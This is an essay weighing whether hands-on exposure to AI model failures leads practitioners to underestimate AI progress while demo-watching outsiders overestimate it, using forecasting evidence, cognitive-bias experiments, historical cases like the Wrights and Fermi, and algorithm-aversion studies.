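# Whether hands-on proximity to model failures makes practitioners underestimate AI progress

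## The two opposing claims and what each one predicts

People who build and maintain AI systems spend much of their working time on failures, such as a training run that collapses, a model-written program that won't start, or a confident answer that includes an invented fact. Most other people know the same systems through product launches, news stories and recorded demonstrations, where they usually succeed. People in both groups forecast how fast AI will improve, and they have argued for years about whose experience is the better guide.

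Suppose an engineer spends the day finding out why a language model that handles her company's refunds has again refunded an order that never existed. That evening, someone without a technical job watches a recording of the same model building a working computer game from a one-sentence request. If someone asked them both when machines will do most office work, the engineer would probably name the later year.

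The software engineer Charity Majors (2026), in *AI enthusiasts are in a race against time*, gives a more realistic version, a composite of many conference talks. A speaker said that rewrites that once took a year or more now took a few weeks of prompting. Managers in the audience looked forward to showing the recording to their reluctant engineers. Other people at the speaker's company told Majors that the same projects had gone terribly, and that some teams were still cleaning up months later. Majors doubts that the speaker meant to mislead anyone. Some people had seen the benefits while others dealt with the problems, and the two groups had no channel for sharing what had happened.

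The proximity claim is that daily contact with model failures makes practitioners underestimate how fast AI will progress. The dazzled-outsider claim is that people who see mainly demonstrations overestimate it. A practitioner here is someone whose job is to build, train, test or debug AI systems. An outsider is anyone else, such as a member of the public, a journalist, an economist or a generalist forecaster.

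### Yudkowsky's case against the view from the workbench

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI risk at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made an early and full case for the proximity claim in his essay "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence" (announced in MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter*, 2017). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that matches people across most cognitive work. Yudkowsky mainly argued that no event short of AGI itself would make everyone agree that it was near. He also listed three reasons that heads of AI laboratories and similar figures gave in popular articles for thinking AGI was decades away. They said they did not know how to build it with present technology. They found even present results painfully hard to get, and thought the public did not appreciate this. They also spent a lot of time with AI systems and so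 saw at first hand how stupid the systems still were.

Yudkowsky answered the first reason with historical examples. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years off, two years before the two of them flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90 percent confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he oversaw one. Yudkowsky argued that not knowing how to do something feels the same whether it is fifty years away or two. He added that a breakthrough arrives when the best-informed people in the field can manage it, so a researcher with average knowledge who sees no route to AGI has learned little about when it will arrive.

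He answered the second reason by arguing that how hard a problem is depends on the tools available at the time. He had asked people on Twitter how many years back they would have to go to find a time when everything the whole research community could do with neural networks could be done in a week by one present-day computer science graduate. The most common answer was five years. Work at the frontier also always feels hard to the people employed to do it, because companies don't pay high salaries for work a graduate student can finish in a week.

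In terms of probability, the second half of that answer means that evidence should move a forecast only if it is more likely under one hypothesis than under the other. If frontier engineers would find their work exhausting whether AGI were three years away or forty, the likelihood ratio is about one, and their exhaustion should not change the forecast. That makes the experience uninformative but not misleading. To explain why forecasts would be too slow, Yudkowsky needed a further claim. He thought that researchers who said "decades" were estimating how long the job would take with their present tools, which gives too long an estimate if the tools improve. This was his reading of what they wrote, and he had no data on how they reached their dates.

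The third reason is closest to the proximity claim, and Yudkowsky's reply to it was the least developed. He said that researchers who wait to be impressed by a system's conversation are waiting for AGI itself. About five years later, machines that could converse sensibly were in wide use, and researchers still disagreed about how far off AGI was. This fits rather poorly with his remark about conversation, although it supports his main thesis rather well.

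The Wright and Fermi stories are also weaker evidence than they look, because a handful of inventors who were wrong shortly before success cannot show that inventors in general tend to underestimate progress. If an invention has a one-in-twenty chance of arriving in any given year, regardless of what came before, the expected wait is still twenty years just before it arrives. A forecaster who says "about twenty years" every year is perfectly calibrated but will look wrong in hindsight. Yudkowsky partly conceded this when he noted that people also said flight was decades away when it really was.

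Yudkowsky also drew evidence from a conference panel where well-known AI researchers agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them for the least impressive feat that they were very confident nobody would achieve within two years. After a silence, two answered. One named a robot that puts away dishes without breaking them. The other named a score of 80 or 90 percent on Winograd schemas, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, where the best recent result was between 50 and 60 percent. A result near 70 percent came out within months, so the prediction still held when Yudkowsky wrote, but by a smaller margin. He concluded that the panel's confidence about the long term had not come from any model of progress, since researchers with such a model would have had short-term predictions ready. But he attributed part of that confidence to the wish to damp hype and win applause, which researchers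 can feel without any hands-on experience of model failures.

Yudkowsky argues in the essay that closeness distorts judgment, but also that extreme closeness corrects it, and this tension matters for any test of the claim. If the best-informed people see a breakthrough coming first, those nearest the leading project should forecast better than everyone else. Fermi, for example, no longer thought a chain reaction impossible by three months before he built his pile.

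### A laboratory insider makes the argument from trends

Julian Schrittwieser, an Anthropic researcher who had earlier worked on game-playing systems at Google DeepMind, made the modern form of the proximity claim in "Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again", published in September 2025. He compared commentary on AI to commentary early in the Covid-19 pandemic, when case numbers were already doubling at a steady rate but most commentators still treated a global outbreak as a remote possibility. He wrote that people notice that models can now write programs but still make mistakes, and conclude that they will never do the work at a human level, even though models a few years earlier could not attempt it at all. Or people chat with two successive models, feel little difference, and decide that progress has stopped.

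Schrittwieser's main evidence was the time horizon, the evaluation organisation METR's measure of the length of task a model completes at a stated success rate. Task length is the time a skilled person needs. METR had found that the horizon at 50 percent success, mostly on software tasks, doubled about every seven months over six years. The best models of late summer 2025 had a horizon of a little over two hours, and Schrittwieser forecast that models would reach eight hours, less than two doublings away, by the middle of 2026. That would take about a year at seven months per doubling. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from Redwood Research, reports a doubling time of roughly 3.5 months for 2025, and at that rate it would take about half as long. According to Fox's *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, the best models of 2026 complete software tasks of eight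 hours or more.

On this measure, the trend was a good guide to progress, and the models' current mistakes would have been a poor one. But Schrittwieser's essay fits poorly with the claim that *closeness* to those mistakes makes people underestimate progress. He was mainly criticizing journalists, politicians and public commentators, who are outsiders. He works at a frontier laboratory, a company that trains some of the most capable models, and must see many failures, yet he was the one forecasting fast progress. His employer also profits if people expect a lot of AI, but neither his job nor that incentive affects the validity of his argument about exponentials.

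### Brooks and the photograph of the Frisbee players

A month before Yudkowsky's essay, the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who had run a large laboratory at MIT and co-founded the robot maker iRobot, set out the reasoning behind the dazzled-outsider claim in "The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI" (Brooks 2017). He argued that people are good at judging one another's abilities from small samples. If a stranger in a foreign city gives clear directions, it is sensible to ask them how to pay on the bus. Someone who says that a photograph shows people playing Frisbee in a park surely knows what shape a Frisbee is, whether it is edible and whether a three-month-old baby can play.

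The image-labelling software of 2017 could produce the caption but had none of this surrounding knowledge. Observers still applied the rule that works for people and wrongly inferred broad competence from one good performance. Brooks thought that vocabulary made this worse, because researchers and their press offices use words such as "learn" and "understand" for abilities much narrower than the words imply when applied to people. He has since applied the argument to language models. The first law in *Rodney Brooks' Three Laws of Artificial Intelligence* is that observers who see an AI system perform a task usually wildly overestimate its general competence.

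Brooks's objection to "exponentialism", another of the seven errors, applies to Schrittwieser's argument, though Brooks made it eight years earlier. Between 2003 and 2007 the storage of a 400-dollar iPod doubled every year, from 10 to 160 gigabytes. Ten more doublings would have given 160,000 gigabytes by 2017. The largest iPhone that year held 256, because customers stopped caring about storage once their whole music collection fitted. Brooks gave three reasons an exponential forecast can fail: growth meets a physical limit, demand dries up, or the process was never exponential. He put AI in the last group because he saw the field as a series of isolated breakthroughs with no law for how often they come. This is a central disagreement between him and Schrittwieser, and results since then on METR's software tasks have supported Schrittwieser.

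Brooks wrote that innovations in robotics and AI take far longer to spread than people imagine, both "in the field and outside the field". But in an interview quoted in El Cronista's *Elon Musk vende humo según el mayor experto en inteligencia artificial*, he contrasted outsiders with practitioners. He said that Stephen Hawking, the astronomer Martin Rees and Elon Musk had all raised the alarm about AI without working in it, while those who did work in it knew how hard it was to make anything work at commercial scale. This matches the second reason on Yudkowsky's list almost word for word, though Brooks presents it as a qualification. The two men agree about what practitioners experience, but only Brooks takes the difficulty as information about timing.

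### Level and rate, capability and deployment

Part of that disagreement goes away once one specifies whether the difficulty is evidence about the level of AI, which is how capable systems are today, or the rate, which is how fast that is changing. Failures show the level directly, but they show the rate only to someone who remembers which earlier failures have gone away.

Scott Aaronson made the point in 2022, in *AlphaCode as a dog speaking mediocre English*, about a DeepMind system that had begun to solve programming-contest problems. He wrote that, compared with the AI of his student days, it was as if a dog were now holding conversations in English and people were complaining about its grammar. In his own essay, Brooks wrote in 2017 that no program could understand one page of computer code as well as a student one month into a first programming class. He was right, but his description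 gave no indication of how much AI would improve over the next nine years. By 2026, according to the Redwood Research essay, Claude had written a C compiler almost entirely by itself, and AI systems had finished software tasks with easily checked results that would take people months or years.

People who don't work hands-on with models make the same mistake. Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* describes a method popular among economists, who start from what AI can do now and assume that the next tasks it automates will resemble the last ones. It cites an influential 2013 paper on jobs and computerisation by Frey and Osborne, who linked the tasks computers could do to those a programmer could spell out as procedures. This is a first reason not to attribute every forecast anchored on the present to proximity.

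Capability is what a system can do when someone tests it. Deployment is what it reliably does in use and what it changes in the economy. The gap between them can be very large. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for scoring models, with figures that OpenAI and Google released about real work inside the two companies. For the best model as of September 1, 2026, at 80 percent success, the extrapolation gave 26.7 hours. OpenAI's central figure was about twelve minutes and Google's about nine, so the extrapolation was 133 times the first and 177 times the second. The 26.7 hours is reconstructed from a general capability index, so the exact ratio is somewhat uncertain, but no plausible correction closes the gap. Naam attributes it to benchmarks needing tasks that a machine can mark right or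 wrong, when real work is messier.

Schrittwieser had also used GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark of realistic job tasks, to forecast that a model would match human experts across many industries before the end of 2026. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) grants that GDPval is carefully made but calls benchmarks a fundamentally flawed way to predict when AI will do people's jobs. An engineer who says "it will not run my department in two years" and a viewer who says "it will solve far harder problems in two years" may both be right, so a fair test has to ask them the same question.

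### Which practitioners, and close to what

The definition of a practitioner covers three different jobs. An academic researcher often works with smaller or older models than the leading companies have. A deploying engineer builds products on released models and sees them fail on customers' messy data. A frontier-lab employee also sees failures, but sees the next model months before the public does, along with the lab's internal trend lines.

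Working closely with models therefore brings both contact with failures and early news of progress, which should push forecasts in opposite directions. If frontier-lab employees forecast fast progress, failures may not distort their judgement, inside information may outweigh the distortion, or people who already expect fast progress may take jobs at these labs. Engineers who deploy models offer a cleaner test because they see many failures and get little advance news. But studies that recruit "domain experts" for their knowledge of the subject seldom separate the three jobs, and some of their experts build nothing.

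### Four predictions

A forecast's error is the predicted year minus the year the milestone arrives, so a positive error means the forecast was too slow. If practitioners predict 2040 and outsiders predict 2030, their errors differ by ten years whenever the milestone arrives, because the arrival year cancels when one error is subtracted from the other. But the arrival year determines who was wrong. If the milestone arrives in 2030, the practitioners were ten years too slow, and if it arrives in 2040, the outsiders were ten years too fast. If it arrives in 2035, each group was off by five years and both claims are true. This is possible because the claims concern different groups, though people often treat them as rivals.

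With that in hand, the claims yield four predictions.

1. **Closer groups give later dates.** Either claim alone would produce this pattern, so finding it cannot choose between them. Failing to find it would hurt both. Researchers can check it at once, without waiting for any milestone.

2. **Closer groups' scored errors lean slower.** A scored forecast is one that somebody recorded in advance and later compared with the outcome. This is the central test of the proximity claim, and it needs a more distant group that answered the same question at the same time.

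3. **More contact with failure lowers one person's forecast.** Engineers may differ from journalists in training, temperament and employer before either group meets a model. Following one person over time, or assigning people at random to see failures, removes most of those differences. It is the only one of the four that looks directly at the supposed cause.

4. **Distant groups' errors lean faster.** The dazzled-outsider claim stands or falls here. It is not enough for outsiders to be more optimistic than practitioners; they have to be more optimistic than events.

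Speech recognition offers a counterexample to the second prediction. In *The AI Illusion*, Roberto Pieraccini (2026), who spent his career building speech systems, recalls that in the 1990s many people in his field thought natural spoken dialogue with machines was a few years away, and that they kept saying so every year for decades. He says he made such promises himself. They saw speech recognisers fail every working day, yet they expected progress to come sooner than it did. This is one man's recollection of one field, and the companies involved had products to sell, but it shows that contact with failure does not guarantee a cautious forecast.

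### Why "everyone underestimated" supports neither claim

AI researchers have repeatedly been surprised by how fast AI improved, and this is the most common argument for the proximity claim. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, from early 2026, a staff member at METR, an organization that measures AI capabilities, no longer found it plausible that AI agents would still fail half of 24-hour software tasks at the end of the year, and guessed at a time horizon of over 100 hours. Being too close to the failures is one possible explanation for the earlier underestimate.

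But Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found nearly all of them too slow, including his own. If practitioners and outsiders both expected a benchmark score in 2030 and it came in 2026, both groups were four years too slow, so the error must come from something they shared rather than from closeness to model failures. Todd's proposed explanation is that in early 2025 nobody could tell whether a recent speed-up would last, so he placed many of his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one.

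A general underestimate does not support the dazzled-outsider claim either, and it counts against that claim on the questions where it occurred, because outsiders expected slower progress there than actually happened. Some forecasts, however, overestimated progress. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Eli Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) scored their own scenario of very rapid progress and found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the pace they had forecast, a figure they later raised to about 75 percent.

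The *order* of the groups can bear on the two claims. Todd found that the public and superforecasters, who are generalists with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. This order appears to be the reverse of what both claims require, since the groups closer to AI expected faster progress. It is not decisive, because Todd's experts may not have worked hands-on with models, and company leaders have inside information and a commercial reason to sound optimistic.

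## Why watching failures, or seeing only demonstrations, could distort a forecast

A forecast of when AI will reach a milestone depends on estimates of today's level and the rate of improvement, and errors in the two have different effects. Suppose the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts doubles every six months. An engineer who knows the doubling time but thinks the present length is a quarter of its true value will put every milestone one year too late, because a factor of four is two doublings. An engineer who knows the present length but thinks it doubles once a year will be two years late on a 16-fold improvement and five years late on a 1,000-fold one. A distorted picture of today's models can therefore explain a forecast that is off by a year or two, but an error of decades requires a mistake about the rate.

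### Failures are easier to remember

Tversky and Kahneman (1973) proposed in *Availability* that people often judge how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. They stressed that this usually works well, since common things are easier to recall than rare ones. It goes wrong when something other than frequency makes the examples memorable.

In one experiment, people listened to a list of 39 names, made up of either 19 famous women and 20 less famous men or 19 famous men and 20 less famous women. Of the 99 listeners asked whether the list had more men or women, 80 wrongly chose the sex with the famous names. In another experiment, 152 people judged whether each of five consonants, such as K, occurs more often as the first or the third letter of English words. Because it is easier to think of words by their first letter, 105 of them chose the first position for most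 of the letters, although all five are more common in the third.

An engineer may remember her failed runs more easily than her successful ones, just as people in the experiments remembered the famous names more easily. A failure may take up her afternoon and become a story she tells at lunch, while a successful run gives her nothing to do. If someone asks her how often the model fails, she may well give too high a number. But this only happens if she answers from memory instead of checking a log of all runs. The experiments also concern how often things occur, so at most they support the claim that she misjudges how often the model fails now, not how fast it is improving.

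In a passage of the same paper that is closer to forecasting, Tversky and Kahneman cite a 1962 study that described people who managed land on flood plains as "prisoners of their experience". The managers treated the worst recent flood as the upper limit of what they needed to worry about. An engineer might likewise treat the best model she has used as the upper limit of what to expect from AI.

The other passage concerns events that seem unique, where past frequencies don't help. Tversky and Kahneman speculated that people then try to construct a story that leads to the event, and judge it very unlikely if they can't. This would fit the researchers Yudkowsky criticized, who saw no route to AGI and concluded that it was far away. It would fit the dazzled outsider equally well, because someone who has just watched a model build a game can easily picture it doing their job. Availability can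 push a forecast either way, so it explains little unless we know what a person has seen.

### Tasks that move with the model

An engineer who always gives a model the longest tasks it can manage has a different problem, which doesn't depend on memory. Suppose the doubling time is again six months, and she always assigns tasks at the length where the model succeeds half the time. She sees a 50 percent failure rate today, next year and the year after. Over those two years that length doubles four times, so her tasks become 16 times longer.

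Suppose the odds of success, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, equal the model's limit divided by the length of the task. This is a simplification, but it correctly gives even odds at the limit. If she had kept her original tasks, the odds after two years would be 16 to 1, and failures would have dropped from 50 percent to about 6 percent. If she had instead made her tasks 32 times longer, the odds would be 1 to 2. She would then see the model fail two-thirds of the time, and might think it had got worse.

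Her failure rate is accurate in each case, but it measures how hard her tasks are relative to the model's limit, so the evidence of progress is in how the tasks have changed. She can correct the error by remembering that she used to ask for single functions and now asks for whole programs, or by rerunning an old set of tests. If she does neither, she will misjudge the rate of progress, so this mechanism could distort her forecast much more than the availability heuristic does.

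This form of the error doesn't affect all practitioners. The most exposed are researchers who write increasingly hard tests and frontier-lab employees who work on whatever the newest model can't yet do. An engineer whose model has handled the same kind of refund for three years should see failures fall. Engineers who deploy models offer the cleaner test of the proximity claim, but some of them may therefore avoid this form of the error altogether.

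### One success in ten attempts

Demonstrations have the opposite effect. Suppose a model succeeds on 30 percent of attempts at a task, and a presenter records ten independent attempts. The chance that all ten fail is 0.7^10, or about 3 percent, so about 97 percent of the time the presenter has at least one success to show. The audience sees only that success.

The chance of getting at least one success in repeated attempts depends on whether the attempts are independent. If a 30 percent success rate means that the model always succeeds on three tasks in ten and always fails on the other seven, ten attempts at one randomly chosen task will produce a success only 30 percent of the time. The presenter can get around this by trying different tasks.

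A model that succeeded 90 percent of the time would look the same in the recording, so a viewer who checks only whether the demonstration worked would miss that improvement. But presenters also move on to harder tasks. Suppose they choose a task that gives them an even chance of at least one success in ten attempts. The model then needs to succeed on only 6.7 percent of attempts, and under the rule for odds given above, the task can be about 14 times as long as the model's limit. If presenters keep choosing tasks this way, that factor stays the same as the model improves, so the tasks in the recordings become 16 times as long in two years, just as the limit does.

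So a viewer who takes the recordings as typical estimates the rate of progress correctly but overestimates the current level. A factor of 14 is a little under four doublings, so the viewer expects every milestone about 23 months too early. With 100 attempts behind each recording, the error would be about three and a half years. It is smaller if viewers adjust for presenters' selection, as most people do with advertisements, though they may not adjust enough.

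By the same numbers, the viewer can truthfully say that a model has done a task years before an engineer can truthfully say it is ready for customers. The viewer sees the task done once the model succeeds on 6.7 percent of attempts. If the engineer requires success 99 percent of the time, the limit has to grow about 1,400-fold first, which takes a little over five years at the assumed rate.

### Straight lines and log-odds

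People also have to decide how to extend a trend. Suppose a model's score on a fixed test rises from 10 to 20 percent in a year. Extending the trend in a straight line adds ten points every year. An alternative is to assume constant growth in the log-odds, the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*) for a score *p*, which means the odds of a correct answer grow by the same factor every year. The odds are 1 to 9 at 10 percent and 1 to 4 at 20 percent, so the factor is 2.25.

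| Years after the 20 percent score | Straight line | Constant growth in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 36% |
| 2 | 40% | 56% |
| 3 | 50% | 74% |
| 4 | 60% | 87% |
| 5 | 70% | 94% |

This second path is natural for a fixed set of tasks. Under the rule used for the engineer's tasks, a model follows this path exactly if its limit doubles at regular intervals, and a factor of 2.25 a year means doubling about every ten months. But both paths fit the two scores perfectly, so a forecaster needs more data or a reason to prefer one path.

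The straight line is behind the log-odds path for only part of the way. It reaches 100 percent after eight years, when a model on the log-odds path still fails about six times in a thousand and needs until a little over ten years to fail less than once in a thousand. If the log-odds path is the true one, a forecaster who draws straight lines will predict too late a date for when a model usually succeeds, and too early a date for when people can stop checking its work.

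Tversky and Kahneman found a related error when they gave high-school students in Israel five seconds to estimate a product. One group saw 8 × 7 × 6 and so on down to 1, and their median guess was 2,250. Another group saw the same numbers in ascending order, and their median guess was 512. The correct answer is 40,320. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people work out the first few steps and then extrapolate too little from there.

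Both groups guessed far too low, which suggests that underestimating fast growth is common and has little to do with closeness to the subject. But the group that started with small numbers guessed lower than the other. Engineers who remember a model's poor early scores may also guess lower, but a five-second arithmetic task given to teenagers is weak evidence about engineers who can plot the scores on a graph.

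### Problems that grow as people work on them

An engineer's experience of failure can also teach her how large the problem is. Second Thoughts' *The AI Progress Paradox*, a blog essay from 2023, argues that people only discover the full size of some problems as they solve parts of them. Developers of a self-driving car can't learn how it copes with blowing rubbish until it can keep to its lane, and it won't drive far enough to meet many fire engines until it can cope with rubbish. Cancer researchers found drugs that worked for one patient and failed for another, and learned that they were dealing with many diseases. Progress on such problems therefore raises estimates of the remaining work.

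The essay argues that this is a reason to expect AGI in decades rather than years, and to be wary of impressive results that don't generalise. Chess seemed to require general intelligence until programs without it played well. On this view, the people who have worked longest on a problem make better forecasts, and outsiders are too optimistic because they have seen only the first layer of the problem.

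A hypothetical example shows when that is right. Suppose a team knows of 100 sub-problems and solves 20 a year, so it expects to finish in five years. During the first year it also discovers 15 new ones, which leaves 95. If both rates continue, the team removes a net five a year and needs 20 years in total. The new sub-problems are a good reason to lengthen the forecast, and an outsider who still expects the work to take five years is wrong.

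Now suppose better tools double the number of problems the team solves each year, to 40 in the second year and 80 in the third, while it still discovers 15 a year. Five problems are left at the end of the third year. An engineer who said "20 years" after the first year was right that new problems would keep appearing, but she assumed her team would keep solving them at the same rate.

Forecasters can also check themselves for the opposite error. If someone's estimated finishing date gets later every year, they should have learned to allow for problems nobody has found yet. Someone whose date keeps getting earlier has probably allowed too much. A good forecaster's revisions should go in both directions, because any predictable revision should already be in the forecast.

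Parts of the essay have aged badly. Second Thoughts observed that language models were succeeding at tasks a person could do in a few minutes without revision, and doubted that they would soon manage long work that required many revisions. Three years later, the best models were completing software tasks that take a skilled person a full working day. But the essay also told readers to expect AI to master particular tasks unexpectedly quickly, because a task may turn out not to need general intelligence.

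### The people one step away

Sociologists of science noticed before the current argument about AI that confidence in a result depends on how close a person is to the work behind it. Harry Collins, who studied physicists trying to detect gravitational waves, wrote in *Changing Order* (1985) that "distance lends enchantment". Scientists who do an experiment know about the adjustments and doubtful readings that went into it. These details drop out as the result passes to other scientists and then to the public, so it looks more certain to people further from the experiment.

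In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a history of missile guidance, Donald MacKenzie drew a curve of uncertainty against distance from the making of the technology. The people who designed and tested guidance systems had many doubts about their accuracy. People one step away, who were committed to the missile programmes and relied on what the designers told them, had few. Uncertainty rose again among people further off who distrusted the institutions or favoured a rival technology such as bombers. MacKenzie called the dip in the middle of the curve the "certainty trough".

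If AI has a certainty trough, the most enthusiastic people should be managers, investors and others whose plans depend on AI but who don't debug it. The managers in Majors's story, who wanted to show their engineers a recording, fit this well. Members of the public with no stake in AI might be as doubtful as the engineers, but for different reasons. A study that compared practitioners with everyone else could then find no difference, because it would average confident managers with a sceptical public.

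The anthropologist Myanna Lahsen tested the trough on climate science in *Seductive Simulations?* (2005), using interviews and long observation of people who build computer models of the atmosphere. She found that the modellers were sometimes less able than some users to see what was wrong with their models, which is direct evidence that building something doesn't reliably make a person doubtful about it. She had difficulty separating makers from users, because scientists at several sites contribute to such a model. Many AI engineers are similarly hard to classify, since they adapt a model that another company trained.

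Collins and MacKenzie wrote about certainty, mostly about existing results and machines. A designer who is unsure how accurate a missile is doesn't have to think that missiles will improve slowly. In a forecast, more uncertainty should widen the range of dates at both ends. An engineer's doubts would make the forecast date too late only if combined with another mechanism, such as the unchanging failure rate.

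### What Wilbur Wright and Enrico Fermi said

The two historical examples in Yudkowsky's essay are the best-known stories of experts who doubted they would succeed shortly before they did. Accounts by the people involved differ from both stories.

Accounts differ on what Wilbur Wright predicted to his brother Orville on the way home from their glider tests in 1901. In a speech in Paris in November 1908, reproduced in *Great Aviation Quotes*, Wilbur recalled saying that people would not fly for fifty years. In another account, quoted in Mississippi State University's *Not within a Thousand Years*, he recalled saying that people would fly one day but that it would "not be within our lifetime". Orville remembered the prediction as a thousand years, and the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission gives his version beside Wilbur's. According to the handbook *Wright Brothers National Memorial, North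 Carolina*, Wilbur first said a thousand years and later reduced it to fifty. These are all later recollections, and Wilbur told the fifty-year version while accepting a gold medal, which may have encouraged him to be self-deprecating. But they agree that he was very pessimistic, and since he was 34 at the time, fifty years would have been roughly the rest of his life.

The circumstances fit the proximity claim fairly well, because Wilbur, who was closer to the failures, was gloomier than a knowledgeable observer. The brothers had built the 1901 glider using published tables of air pressure, and it lifted far less than they expected. Wilbur considered the season a failure, although they had broken the distance record for gliding. Octave Chanute, an engineer who had tested gliders himself, watched them and told them that nobody had ever had better results. He urged them to continue.

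But Wilbur made his famous prediction when he was most pessimistic, and more hands-on work also ended that pessimism. The brothers built a wind tunnel, tested more than 200 wing shapes in about two months, and replaced the published tables with their own. In 1902 they made nearly 1,000 glides, and Wilbur wrote to his father that the new machine was a great improvement on anything anyone had built.

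Fermi's case is weaker still. If Anyone Builds It's *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, a recent retelling by people who warn about AI, has the physicist Isidor Rabi asking Fermi whether nuclear chain reactions were real, and Fermi answering "Nuts!" According to *The Intellectual Migration*, which contains the account of Leo Szilard, who was in the room for the second half of the exchange, Fermi had already thought of the chain reaction himself and talked about it at a meeting in Washington. Szilard sent Rabi to ask him to keep it secret, and Fermi answered that request with "Nuts!" When Szilard and Rabi went to ask why, Fermi said there was a "remote possibility", which he put at 10 percent, that splitting uranium released neutrons and so allowed a chain reaction.

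That was around the end of January 1939, before anyone at Columbia University, where they worked, had measured whether such neutrons existed. A 10 percent chance is far from impossible, and Rabi pointed out that it was high enough to matter if it meant they might all die. Fermi also changed his mind quickly. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* describes a news release of 24 February that quoted him as saying the possibility of a chain reaction was certainly present. By the middle of March, his group and Szilard's had found the neutrons and estimated that each split nucleus released about two, which made a chain reaction look barely possible.

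Szilard is the better example of someone whom failures discouraged. He had looked for a chain reaction for years, and after his last candidate, indium, failed, he wrote to the British Admiralty on 21 December 1938 to withdraw his patent. That same month, chemists in Berlin split uranium. Szilard had learned from his experiments that indium would not work, but they gave him no information about uranium. When he heard the news in January, he changed his mind at once and cancelled the withdrawal by telegram.

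A few months later the same people made the opposite mistake and were too optimistic. Szilard recalled that after he and Fermi had worked hard on a mixture of uranium and water, they were inclined to think it would sustain a chain reaction. George Placzek, a physicist visiting from Cornell, explained why it would not.

People also pick such stories after learning how things turned out, which leaves out the doubters who were right. Suppose 1,000 researchers each work on a different invention, and each correctly gives it a 10 percent chance of working within three years. About 100 of the inventions will work, and the doubts of the researchers behind them will later sound foolish. The other 900 or so researchers will have expressed the same doubts about inventions that failed, and hardly anyone will repeat what they said. To find out whether inventors lean towards pessimism, one would have to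 collect their forecasts before the results were known, including the hopeful ones about uranium and water.

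## Experiments on what people infer from a machine's mistakes

Psychologists and economists have run many experiments in which they randomly chose who would see a machine fail. This design can test whether seeing failures makes people pessimistic, but the researchers usually measured whether people still trusted the machine afterwards and hardly ever asked how fast it would improve.

### Losing faith in the better forecaster

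Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey ran the best-known of these experiments, reported in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). They asked 361 people, mostly in their early twenties, to act as business school admissions officers. Participants saw eight facts about a real past applicant, such as test scores and work experience, and predicted how well that person had done relative to classmates. A statistical model also made predictions from the same facts.

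The researchers randomly split the participants into four groups of about 90. One group made 15 practice predictions and learned the right answers, another watched the model make 15, a third did both, and the fourth did neither. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for their own predictions or the model's on ten more applicants. Each prediction within five percentiles of the truth earned them a dollar.

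The model was the better choice for every group. In this task, its predictions had a correlation of 0.53 with the outcomes, compared with 0.16 for people's own predictions, and choosing it would have earned them an average of $1.78 instead of $1.38. But people who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it than people who had not, even if they had also seen it outperform them. Their average confidence in it was about 2.5 on a five-point scale, compared with a little over 3 for people who had not seen it perform. Seeing their own larger errors did not significantly lower their confidence in themselves. Dietvorst and colleagues called this reluctance to use a superior model "algorithm aversion", using "algorithm" to mean any fixed rule or formula for making forecasts.

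The result held when the alternative was a stranger's predictions rather than the participant's own. It also held in a different task, in which 1,036 people recruited online guessed where US states ranked by number of airline passengers. The model's average error was about half that of the participants. In a smaller version with 410 people, watching the model still made people less willing to use it, but the effect was no longer statistically significant among those who had seen the model outperform them.

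The larger airline experiment also measured how well people expected the model to do, and seeing the model's errors made those expectations more accurate. People who had seen no predictions expected it to get 30 of the 50 states exactly right, while people who had watched it expected 15 or 16. It got 6, so both estimates were far too high. The people who had watched it went wrong when they chose whether to bet on it. Among people who thought the model would get more states exactly right than they would, 63 percent of those who hadn't seen it err bet on it, against 55 percent of those who had.

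The proximity claim is true only if seeing a machine fail leads people to underestimate it. Someone who starts out greatly overestimating a machine can lose a lot of confidence and still be too optimistic.

In most of the experiments, Dietvorst and colleagues also asked participants how they compared with the model on particular abilities. Participants thought the human forecaster would learn from mistakes and improve with practice more than the model would. They were right about this model, which was a fixed formula. An engineer who thinks the same about the language model she works with may also be right, since that version might never change. But its developer will probably replace it within months, and if she extends the belief to AI in general, she will misjudge the rate of progress. These questions are the closest the experiments come to the mechanism the proximity claim depends on,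 and the researchers described them as purely exploratory.

Unlike the participants, practitioners also have some control over the machine. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018) that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify it even slightly. An engineer can change the instructions or add a check after a failure, so she may lose less confidence than someone who can only watch.

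### Preferring the algorithm before seeing it fail

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that people who had seen no errors preferred algorithms, although many writers have cited algorithm aversion as a general dislike of them. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, received the advice "163 pounds", and guessed again. Half read that the number came from an algorithm, and half that it was the average guess of earlier participants. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm averaged those guesses.

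The measure was weight on advice, the share of the distance to the advice that a person moves:

weight on advice = (second guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess)

Someone who guesses 143 pounds, sees advice of 163 and changes to 152 has moved 9/20 of the way to the advice, which is a weight of 45 percent. That was the average for people who thought the advice came from an algorithm, compared with 30 percent for people who thought it came from other participants. The researchers found similar gaps when people predicted the chart positions of songs and whether one stranger would find another attractive. They also asked 119 other researchers, recruited mainly through a mailing list for the study of judgement, to predict the result of the attraction experiment. On average, this group wrongly expected people to give more weight to human advice.

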